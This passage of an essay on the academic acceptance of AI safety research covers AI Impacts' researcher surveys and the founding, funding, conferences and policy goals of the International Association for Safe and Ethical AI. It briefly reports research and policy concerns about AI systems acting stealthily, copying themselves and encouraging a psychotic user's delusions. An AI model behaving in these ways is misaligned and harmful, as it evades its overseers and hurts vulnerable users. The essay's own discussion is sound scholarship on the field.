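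The passage describes the problem Russell sees but leaves out his proposed solution, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Bostrom or Yudkowsky could have agreed with every sentence. The answers therefore show that many researchers in the field accepted the worry, but not what they thought of the beneficial AI agenda.

Russell's name may also have affected the answers. If the insider argument is right, some respondents rated the problem higher because they saw his name. AI Impacts could easily test this by showing half the respondents the same passage without it.

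### Whether opinion changed before ChatGPT

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with now. In 2016, 49% of 167 respondents said "more" or "much more". This rose to 68% of 263 in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023. The proportion who chose "much more" rose from 14% to 33% and then to 34%.

AI Impacts closed the 2022 survey on 3 August, nearly four months before ChatGPT's release, so 19 points of the 21-point rise came before ChatGPT. With samples this small, chance could easily shift the 2016 figure by about 8 points in either direction and the 2022 figure by about 6. That is too little to explain the 19-point rise, but chance alone could explain the last two points.

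Some evidence suggests that the change came even earlier. A different team surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the priority researchers gave to safety had grown significantly since 2016, but notes that the two surveys defined safety differently, which may account for some of the difference. If the growth was real, it happened before the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and the fourth edition of Russell's textbook.

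People who credit language models for the change have two replies. The first is that specialists had been reading about large language models for years before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. This could explain some of the change by 2022, but it is less convincing for 2019.

Their second reply is that the question asked whether safety should have more priority than it currently has. By October 2023 governments were preparing for the Bletchley summit and safety was getting far more attention than a year earlier. A researcher satisfied with that increase should have switched to "about the same". Hardly any did on balance, so the amount of safety research respondents wanted may have risen a good deal after ChatGPT without showing up in the answers.

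Other answers did change between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047, after shifting by only one year in the six years before 2022. But over the same year, the proportion of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction fell from 48% to 38%.

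The proportion who thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems also fell, from 40% to 30%. AI Impacts recruited from more conferences in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added conferences held similar opinions to the rest.

This may explain why the papers came later than the change of opinion. In 2022 a researcher could think that Russell had described a very important problem and still see no point in working on it, because dangerous machines seemed decades away and there was nothing to experiment on. After ChatGPT, the machines seemed closer and the experiments were easy. By his own account, Bengio had understood Russell's argument in 2019 but changed his research only after ChatGPT. If this is right, much of the agreement came from something other than ChatGPT, and researchers who already agreed began working on the problem because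 of language models.

Between 2016 and 2022 researchers were exposed to Russell's talks, Bostrom's book, the companies' safety teams, the new grants and a run of impressive results in machine learning. AI Impacts didn't ask which of these had affected them, so the survey can't show what was responsible.

### What the respondents meant by safety

AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks, with examples ranging from interpretability and formal verification to policy and long-term existential risk. In 2023 half the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no significant difference to the answers, according to the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. Under this definition, a respondent who wanted more verification research but dismissed the idea of extinction could have answered "much more".

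Researchers in the 2019 survey understood "AI safety" broadly. Of those surveyed, 15% said they were very familiar with it, which on the survey's scale meant they had worked on it. But by the three-conference count, only one in 300 accepted papers that year was a safety paper. Most of the 15% were presumably thinking of robustness, fairness or reliability, which supports the view that the field had its own idea of safety before it adopted one from outside.

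In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% a year earlier. Someone can hold this opinion and still take Russell's argument seriously, but the result suggests that much of the field considered most other warnings ill-informed.

Agreement with the argument doesn't require much knowledge of the research either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a smaller survey in which 47% of AI experts said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources. Russell's passage includes the same idea, and researchers can evidently find it plausible when someone explains it, without having read the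 literature it comes from. The safety researchers in the survey knew somewhat less about technical machine learning than the others did.

### Who answered

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. In 2022 it wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 (17%) answered. In 2023 it wrote to 18,459 working addresses, collected from six conferences and journals, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 responses (15%). The 2016 survey had 352 participants, according to *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017). Each person saw only some of the questions, so far fewer answered any one of them.

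A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't care about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. If only 40% of those who didn't reply would have wanted more priority for safety, the true share for 2023 would be about 45% instead of 70%.

Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is normal for a survey of this size, since about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. That shows the survey did no worse than others, but not that its sample was representative. More usefully, they compared the people who answered with the people they had invited, and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were about a third less likely to take part, but seniority made little difference to how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

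The bias should also distort the change in support for safety research less than the level of support. If worried researchers were always more willing to reply, all three surveys would overstate support, but the rise between 2016 and 2022 could still be about right. The rise would be misleading only if the bias had grown, which is possible because by 2022 many more people had heard of AI risk and had an opinion they wanted to express.

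Other surveys that Grace and colleagues review had mixed results. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but only about 5% of the target group took part. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. Nobody seems to have asked professors separately about Russell's argument, which is a pity because they influence admissions and hiring.

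AI Impacts has not published a survey from the years when safety papers increased fastest. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to a question from AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. The journal article she and her colleagues published that October covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

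## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Shortly after AI Impacts closed its 2023 survey, governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Their enthusiasm for working together soon faded, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation. In May 2024 Russell became chair of a steering committee that aimed to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". That November the project became a nonprofit, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), with Russell as president and its headquarters in Paris.

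A new professional body is one of the five signs of academic acceptance. Researchers usually found a society to meet, publish and award prizes, but Russell's committee founded the association because it was worried about governments losing interest in AI risk. Universities were by then publishing on the subject faster than ever.

### Mission and governance

The association's mission, as its main known donor words it, is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". "Guaranteed" recalls the "provably aligned" systems that Russell called for in 2014. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, a page where a laboratory lists the association as a partner, has a milder version without that word. Many safety researchers would probably find the milder version easier to accept, since most of their work can reveal or reduce faults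 but seldom guarantees anything.

The association's leadership was still provisional more than a year after the founding. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of the association's first question-and-answer webinar in January 2026, lists Russell as president pro tempore. Mark Nitzberg, also of Berkeley, was interim executive director. A council develops the association's policies and advises on its four areas of work: community, research, policy and education.

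The community committee shows how broad the association is meant to be. Its members include Francesca Rossi of IBM, who won one of the 2015 safety grants; Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face; Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body; and Helen McElhinney, who runs CDAC Network. McElhinney also chairs a working group on people's right to know when an AI system is making decisions about them.

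CDAC Network puts the association's membership at more than 2,000, and Stellar Moments counted 136 affiliated organisations in January 2026. The affiliates include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which is a university centre, and CDAC Network itself, which is a humanitarian charity. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, reported that it had been "invited to become an Affiliate". Because affiliates need not be academic, these numbers are a poor guide to how many academics have joined, whether from computer science departments or elsewhere.

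### Money without company gifts

According to Stellar Moments, the association accepts no corporate gifts, to be independent of the large technology companies. FAccT, the fairness conference, has had more trouble staying independent, since sponsors paid for nearly half of its 2022 expenses.

But the association has a large and familiar private donor. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) announced $1,850,000 for general support five days before the first conference. A second notice with the same title (Future of Life Institute, 2026) added $1,950,000 in July 2026. The two grants total $3.8 million, more than half of the institute's first round of safety grants in 2015. They also equal about $1,900 for each of 2,000 members, so subscriptions could hardly replace them.

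The donor, the Future of Life Institute, has strong opinions. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and its president, Tegmark, gave a keynote at the association's first conference. There is no sign that the institute dictates the association's positions, and Russell had held similar views for years. Still, a sceptical computer scientist may reasonably question the claim that the association is independent.

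Stellar Moments adds that the association runs entirely on volunteers. That claim is hard to reconcile with $3.8 million in general support, unless it refers mainly to the council and committees. Even an all-volunteer association, though, would need money to hold a free conference in Paris.

### The first conference

The association held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. Attendance was free but by invitation only, and applicants had to send a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. CDAC Network says the event drew thousands of participants, though that figure probably includes people who watched the livestream.

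The speakers came from a wider range of fields than those at any of the earlier safety workshops. ICT4Peace lists keynotes by Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Anca Dragan, whom one might expect at a safety conference. Mitchell spoke on developing ethical AI, the economist Joseph Stiglitz on economic risk, the journalist Maria Ressa on the media, and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research on sustainability. Other sessions covered alignment, interpretability, safety engineering and manipulation, and Russell gave the closing statement.

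The speakers disagreed about what the main problem was. Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* summarizes several of the talks. Stiglitz held that AI's main problems are sociopolitical, not technical, because companies' interests differ from society's. Tegmark warned that artificial general intelligence would be "game over for humanity", in Knott's summary, and wanted countries to prevent anyone from building it. Crawford was concerned about energy. She pointed out that people often use a technology more when it becomes more efficient, as better roads bring more traffic, so more efficient language models might not reduce emissions.

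They did all want regulation. Stiglitz wanted new rules on tax, intellectual property and online information. Crawford wanted regulators to make companies account for their energy sources and emissions. Tegmark pointed to drug regulation, where no company tells the regulator that next year's release is inevitable. People who think companies need firmer rules can work together without agreeing on which harm is worst, but they would find it harder to agree on a research programme.

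One session did address a gap in Russell's own programme, which is how a machine should serve many people who want different things. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, deals with that problem, and Knott describes a session on applying it to alignment. The difficulty is old and easy to state. Suppose three people rank three policies for a machine:

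- Ana prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Cy prefers C to A, and A to B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the machine adopts, a majority would prefer another. Even perfect information about everyone's preferences would leave the machine with no majority choice to follow. Someone has to choose a rule for combining preferences, and that choice is partly political.

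### The call to action and the summit

At the end of the conference, the association issued a ten-point call to action in which it asked for international cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. The request for public money is directly relevant to universities, where safety research still relies heavily on private donors.

The call had little visible effect on the summit that followed. According to Knott, 58 countries signed a statement that contained nothing concrete about AI risks or safety and did not mention the *International AI Safety Report* that had come out of Bletchley. The United States and Britain declined to sign, but the American vice-president, JD Vance, objected to too much regulation rather than too little, warning that it could "strangle" AI.

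Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* welcomed the summit's neglect of existential risk and repeated the distraction argument. The dispute had evidently continued despite two days of shared keynotes.

In the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), an attendee made the friendlier criticism that the conference had mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, and argued that the debate must also include sceptics of regulation. One such sceptic, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, spoke at a separate conference on AI, science and society in Paris that week. According to Knott's notes, he called AI regulation "medieval". Because IASEAI selects its audience from people who apply to attend, it is unlikely to hear much from researchers who agree with him.

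### The second conference

The second conference took place at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, though Forbes may have used "researchers" loosely, since officials and campaigners also attended. The reported figure is over three times the number of invitations to the Berkeley centre's workshop that year.

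Governance was a large part of the programme. *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26* (Werner, 2026) announced a full-day workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?". A panel discussed an index of AI and human rights, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Paris, France*. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports an emphasis on international "red lines", meaning behaviour that no AI system should be allowed to engage in.

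Some of the workshops were easy to get into, as workshops usually are. The organizers of AIMII, a new workshop on manipulation and information integrity, asked for posters and short talks by 10 January and promised decisions by 17 January. That left a week for review, which is enough time to decide whether an abstract is on topic but hardly enough to check its results.

*IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes one of the technical contributions, a design called GRACE that separates deciding what an AI agent may do from deciding what would work best. A person acting as a moral instructor gives feedback, and one part of the system uses it to learn logical rules about which actions are permitted in which circumstances. A second part wraps around the agent and picks the most effective action within those rules, and a third checks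 that the agent complies. The researchers used an AI therapy assistant as their example.

Like an assistance game, GRACE has the machine learn from a person instead of relying on its designers to specify everything in advance. But DFKI's description does not require the agent to be uncertain about its goal. The agent has limits on how it may pursue the goal, and if the goal is wrong, those limits have to prevent the resulting harm. Researchers at DFKI also helped organise a workshop on human oversight, where participants discussed what makes oversight effective and how it differs from other ways of involving people.

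### What the proceedings contain

The association published the conference papers on 15 July 2026. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference has 58 items, about half as many as AAAI's alignment track had that year. The papers are ordered alphabetically by first author, so the 25 on pages 369 to 723, from Li to Scher, should be a fairly arbitrary sample of subjects. Going by their titles, they divide as follows.

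| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law, policy and governance | 8 | The EU's AI Act; a treaty against building superintelligence too early |
| Testing and controlling AI systems | 5 | Whether models can act stealthily; training that accidentally weakens safeguards |
| Privacy, bias and fairness | 4 | Keeping private information in context; fair recommendations |
| Health | 3 | Chatbots' answers to users with psychosis |
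| Product approval and self-driving cars | 2 | A simulator for rare driving situations |
| Work and the environment | 2 | Which tasks people want robots to do; AI companies' environmental policies |
| The divide between safety and ethics research | 1 | Roytburg and Miller |

Some of these papers could go in another row, and a few more papers either way would change the proportions. But the mix clearly differs from that of the large machine learning conferences, where interpretability and alignment training dominate safety research. Law and policy is the largest group here. At least two of the 25 papers are based on asking people questions, one about automation and one about how Americans want AI governed. Silva and Oduro found very few such studies among safety papers elsewhere.

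The disciplines seem to be mixed too. Computer scientists and engineers wrote most of the technical papers, while the titles on EU law and mental health support suggest that lawyers and clinicians wrote those. Some subjects need both kinds of author. A chatbot that encourages a psychotic user's delusions is a safety failure in the ordinary sense, and it also causes the kind of present harm to vulnerable people that ethics researchers study. A reviewer at a machine learning conference might not know enough psychiatry to judge a paper on this problem, and a psychiatric journal might not find anyone who could judge the testing method.

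None of the 25 titles mentions assistance games, inverse reinforcement learning or uncertainty about human objectives. Russell's influence is clearer from the list of authors, which includes Fisac, Bajcsy and Shah, who all did their doctorates at Berkeley. Fisac co-wrote two of the papers, one with Bajcsy, and Shah co-wrote the paper on stealth with Krakovna and others. Fisac's two papers come from control theory. One is about learning by trial and error while a filter blocks unsafe actions, and the other about steering a language model back from danger instead of just having it refuse.

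The first of these is also the only one of the 25 papers with "provably" in its title. Few authors at the conference offered guarantees, although the association's stated goal is guaranteed safety.

### Policy priorities in 2026

By the January 2026 webinar, the council had narrowed about 50 proposals down to a short list of goals. Stellar Moments gives five for policy:

- People should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.
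- Conversations with AI systems should stay private, and companies should not train on them.
- Governments should limit lethal autonomous weapons.
- AI systems should not cross red lines such as copying themselves, advising on biological weapons or impersonating people.
- AI systems should not make children emotionally dependent on them.

All of these policies could appeal to an ethics researcher as much as to someone worried about extinction, which is presumably why they were selected. None depends on machines being uncertain about what people want. Russell explained that idea when asked about cultural differences, saying that he did not propose to program a single set of values into AI. The idea also appears in the association's research plans, which include formally specifying what users want.

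A company would have to prove that its system complies with the red lines before releasing it, as an aircraft maker has to prove compliance before an aircraft carries passengers. Russell would permit lower failure rates for more serious harms. He suggested that a system impersonating a human once a month might be tolerable, whereas the acceptable risk of human extinction might be one in 100 million a year, or about one in a million over a century.

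Nobody can currently show that a large language model meets a limit like that. Russell compared the situation to an airline industry that breeds enormous birds and cannot promise that they won't eat the passengers, because it does not know how the birds work. He concluded that training a giant opaque model may be the wrong way to build AI for important uses. A strict version of the red lines could therefore rule out the technology that most of the field now studies. Many researchers who would support people's right to know when they are talking to a machine would object to that.

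Russell also favours having computer chips check a proof of safety before they run a program. Making chips takes enormously expensive factories and tens of thousands of engineers, whereas anyone can copy software, so a rule for hardware is much harder to evade. But a chip can only check a proof that someone has written, and nobody has yet written one for a language model.

### Compared with AAAI and ACM

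The association already reviews and publishes papers, as an established learned society does. AAAI Press helps with publication. Its staff check the format, register each paper so that others can cite it, and limit the main text to ten pages. Seventeen years after an AAAI panel played down the radical scenarios, the press produced a volume that includes a proposed treaty against superintelligence. The change is striking, but the press is providing a service. AAAI did not choose the papers and need not agree with them.

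The older societies can do much more for a researcher's career. According to AAAI, its regular members can reach a senior grade after five years and can also become fellows. ACM gives the Turing Award, the most famous prize in computing. Even deans who have never heard of alignment understand these honours. The new association lists awards among its activities, but hiring committees take years to start noticing a new prize.

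AAAI's members also vote for its executive council, whereas CDAC Network says that McElhinney was "appointed" to the new association's council. Appointment is a sensible way to start, and probably the only way to balance safety researchers, ethicists and charities in the first year. But an unelected council has a weaker claim to speak for the association's members, and an even weaker claim to speak for the field.

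The association may attempt something more ambitious on professional conduct than ACM's general code of ethics. The association's council has considered a binding principle on autonomous weapons, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule against doctors taking part in executions. The principle would be harder to enforce than the medical rule, because doctors can lose the licence they need to practise, while anyone can write software for a weapon and companies can hire people who never joined the association. Its main effect would be to give engineers a respectable reason to refuse such work.

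The association is also seeking liaison status with ISO, the international standards organisation, and accreditation with the United Nations and UNESCO. Standards could be its most useful work. In the webinar, Russell argued that if companies were liable for harm they would need insurance, and insurers would then insist on safety measures. He cited the precedent of early electrical wiring, which caused fires and electrocutions and led insurers to jointly set up Underwriters Laboratories to test products. Insurers would need someone to write the safety measures down, and an association whose members include engineers, lawyers and ethicists could help with this in a way that a machine learning conference does not.

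### Scholarship and advocacy

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI makes it easier for safety and ethics researchers to meet. Its proceedings include work by people from both fields, including Roytburg and Miller's paper on the divide between them, and Bo and colleagues found most of their interviewees through the association. A doctoral student whose subject belongs to both fields now has a conference where she can present her work without hiding its connection to either one.

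Uniting ethics and safety researchers also has a political advantage. Companies and governments can easily ignore two groups that contradict each other about which risks are real. When one council asks for both child protection and red lines on self-copying systems, its requests are harder to dismiss as science fiction or a narrow complaint about bias. But the partnership could become lopsided. The president, the interim director and the main known donor all come from the safety side, and ethics researchers who already thought safety had taken their funding and attention may see the association as a continuation of that. The council's priorities suggest that its members have taken some care to avoid this imbalance.

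Combining scholarship with advocacy also risks putting off researchers who disagree with the association's positions. Learned societies do lobby, and AAAI lists "governmental outreach" among its activities, but a researcher can join AAAI for the conference and the magazine without holding any view on regulation. It would be odd to join the new association while opposing its call for binding standards. Its reviewers may be fair to a careful paper arguing that pre-release approval does more harm than good, but a researcher who wrote one would probably submit it elsewhere.

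Russell's politics make it harder for the association to be neutral. In the webinar he blamed venture capitalists for turning the Republican party against AI regulation, which he said had been a bipartisan cause before the 2024 election. He may well be right, but the association wants to advise governments of all kinds, and officials in Washington could reasonably regard its president as an opponent. However, an association that avoided offending anyone would struggle to be the civil-society voice its founders wanted, and the attendee from the Center for AI Policy wanted firmer rules as well as a wider debate.

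### Cause or consequence

The association was founded too late to have caused most of the growth in universities' acceptance of safety research. It became a legal entity in November 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. By then, AAAI had run a safety track twice, safety papers were multiplying at the main conferences, and most researchers in the 2022 survey had said they wanted safety to have higher priority. Its first proceedings did not appear until July 2026.

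The founders could gather such a crowd because much had changed since 2014, when Russell had a handful of non-profit institutes to work with. Ten years later he could draw on two Turing Award winners who had recently changed their minds, government institutes that tested models, and hundreds of people with safety papers to present. Some kind of society was therefore likely to form even without him, and Bengio, who was already chairing the international report, could have led it. Under someone else, it might have been a more ordinary scholarly body or left ethics out of its name. So it is clearer that Russell shaped what the association became than that he made such a society possible.

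The association might still make a difference to faculty hiring and teaching, which have changed more slowly than research output. The number of papers responds to a new technology within a year or two, but faculty posts and degree courses take longer. A department considering a candidate who works on both privacy and loss of control may not know where research like hers is published, and a reviewed conference with a recognised publisher gives it a place to look. Teaching will be harder to influence because the association's education work aims to improve public understanding of AI risks, while ACM and AAAI help write the curriculum guidelines that computer science departments consult.
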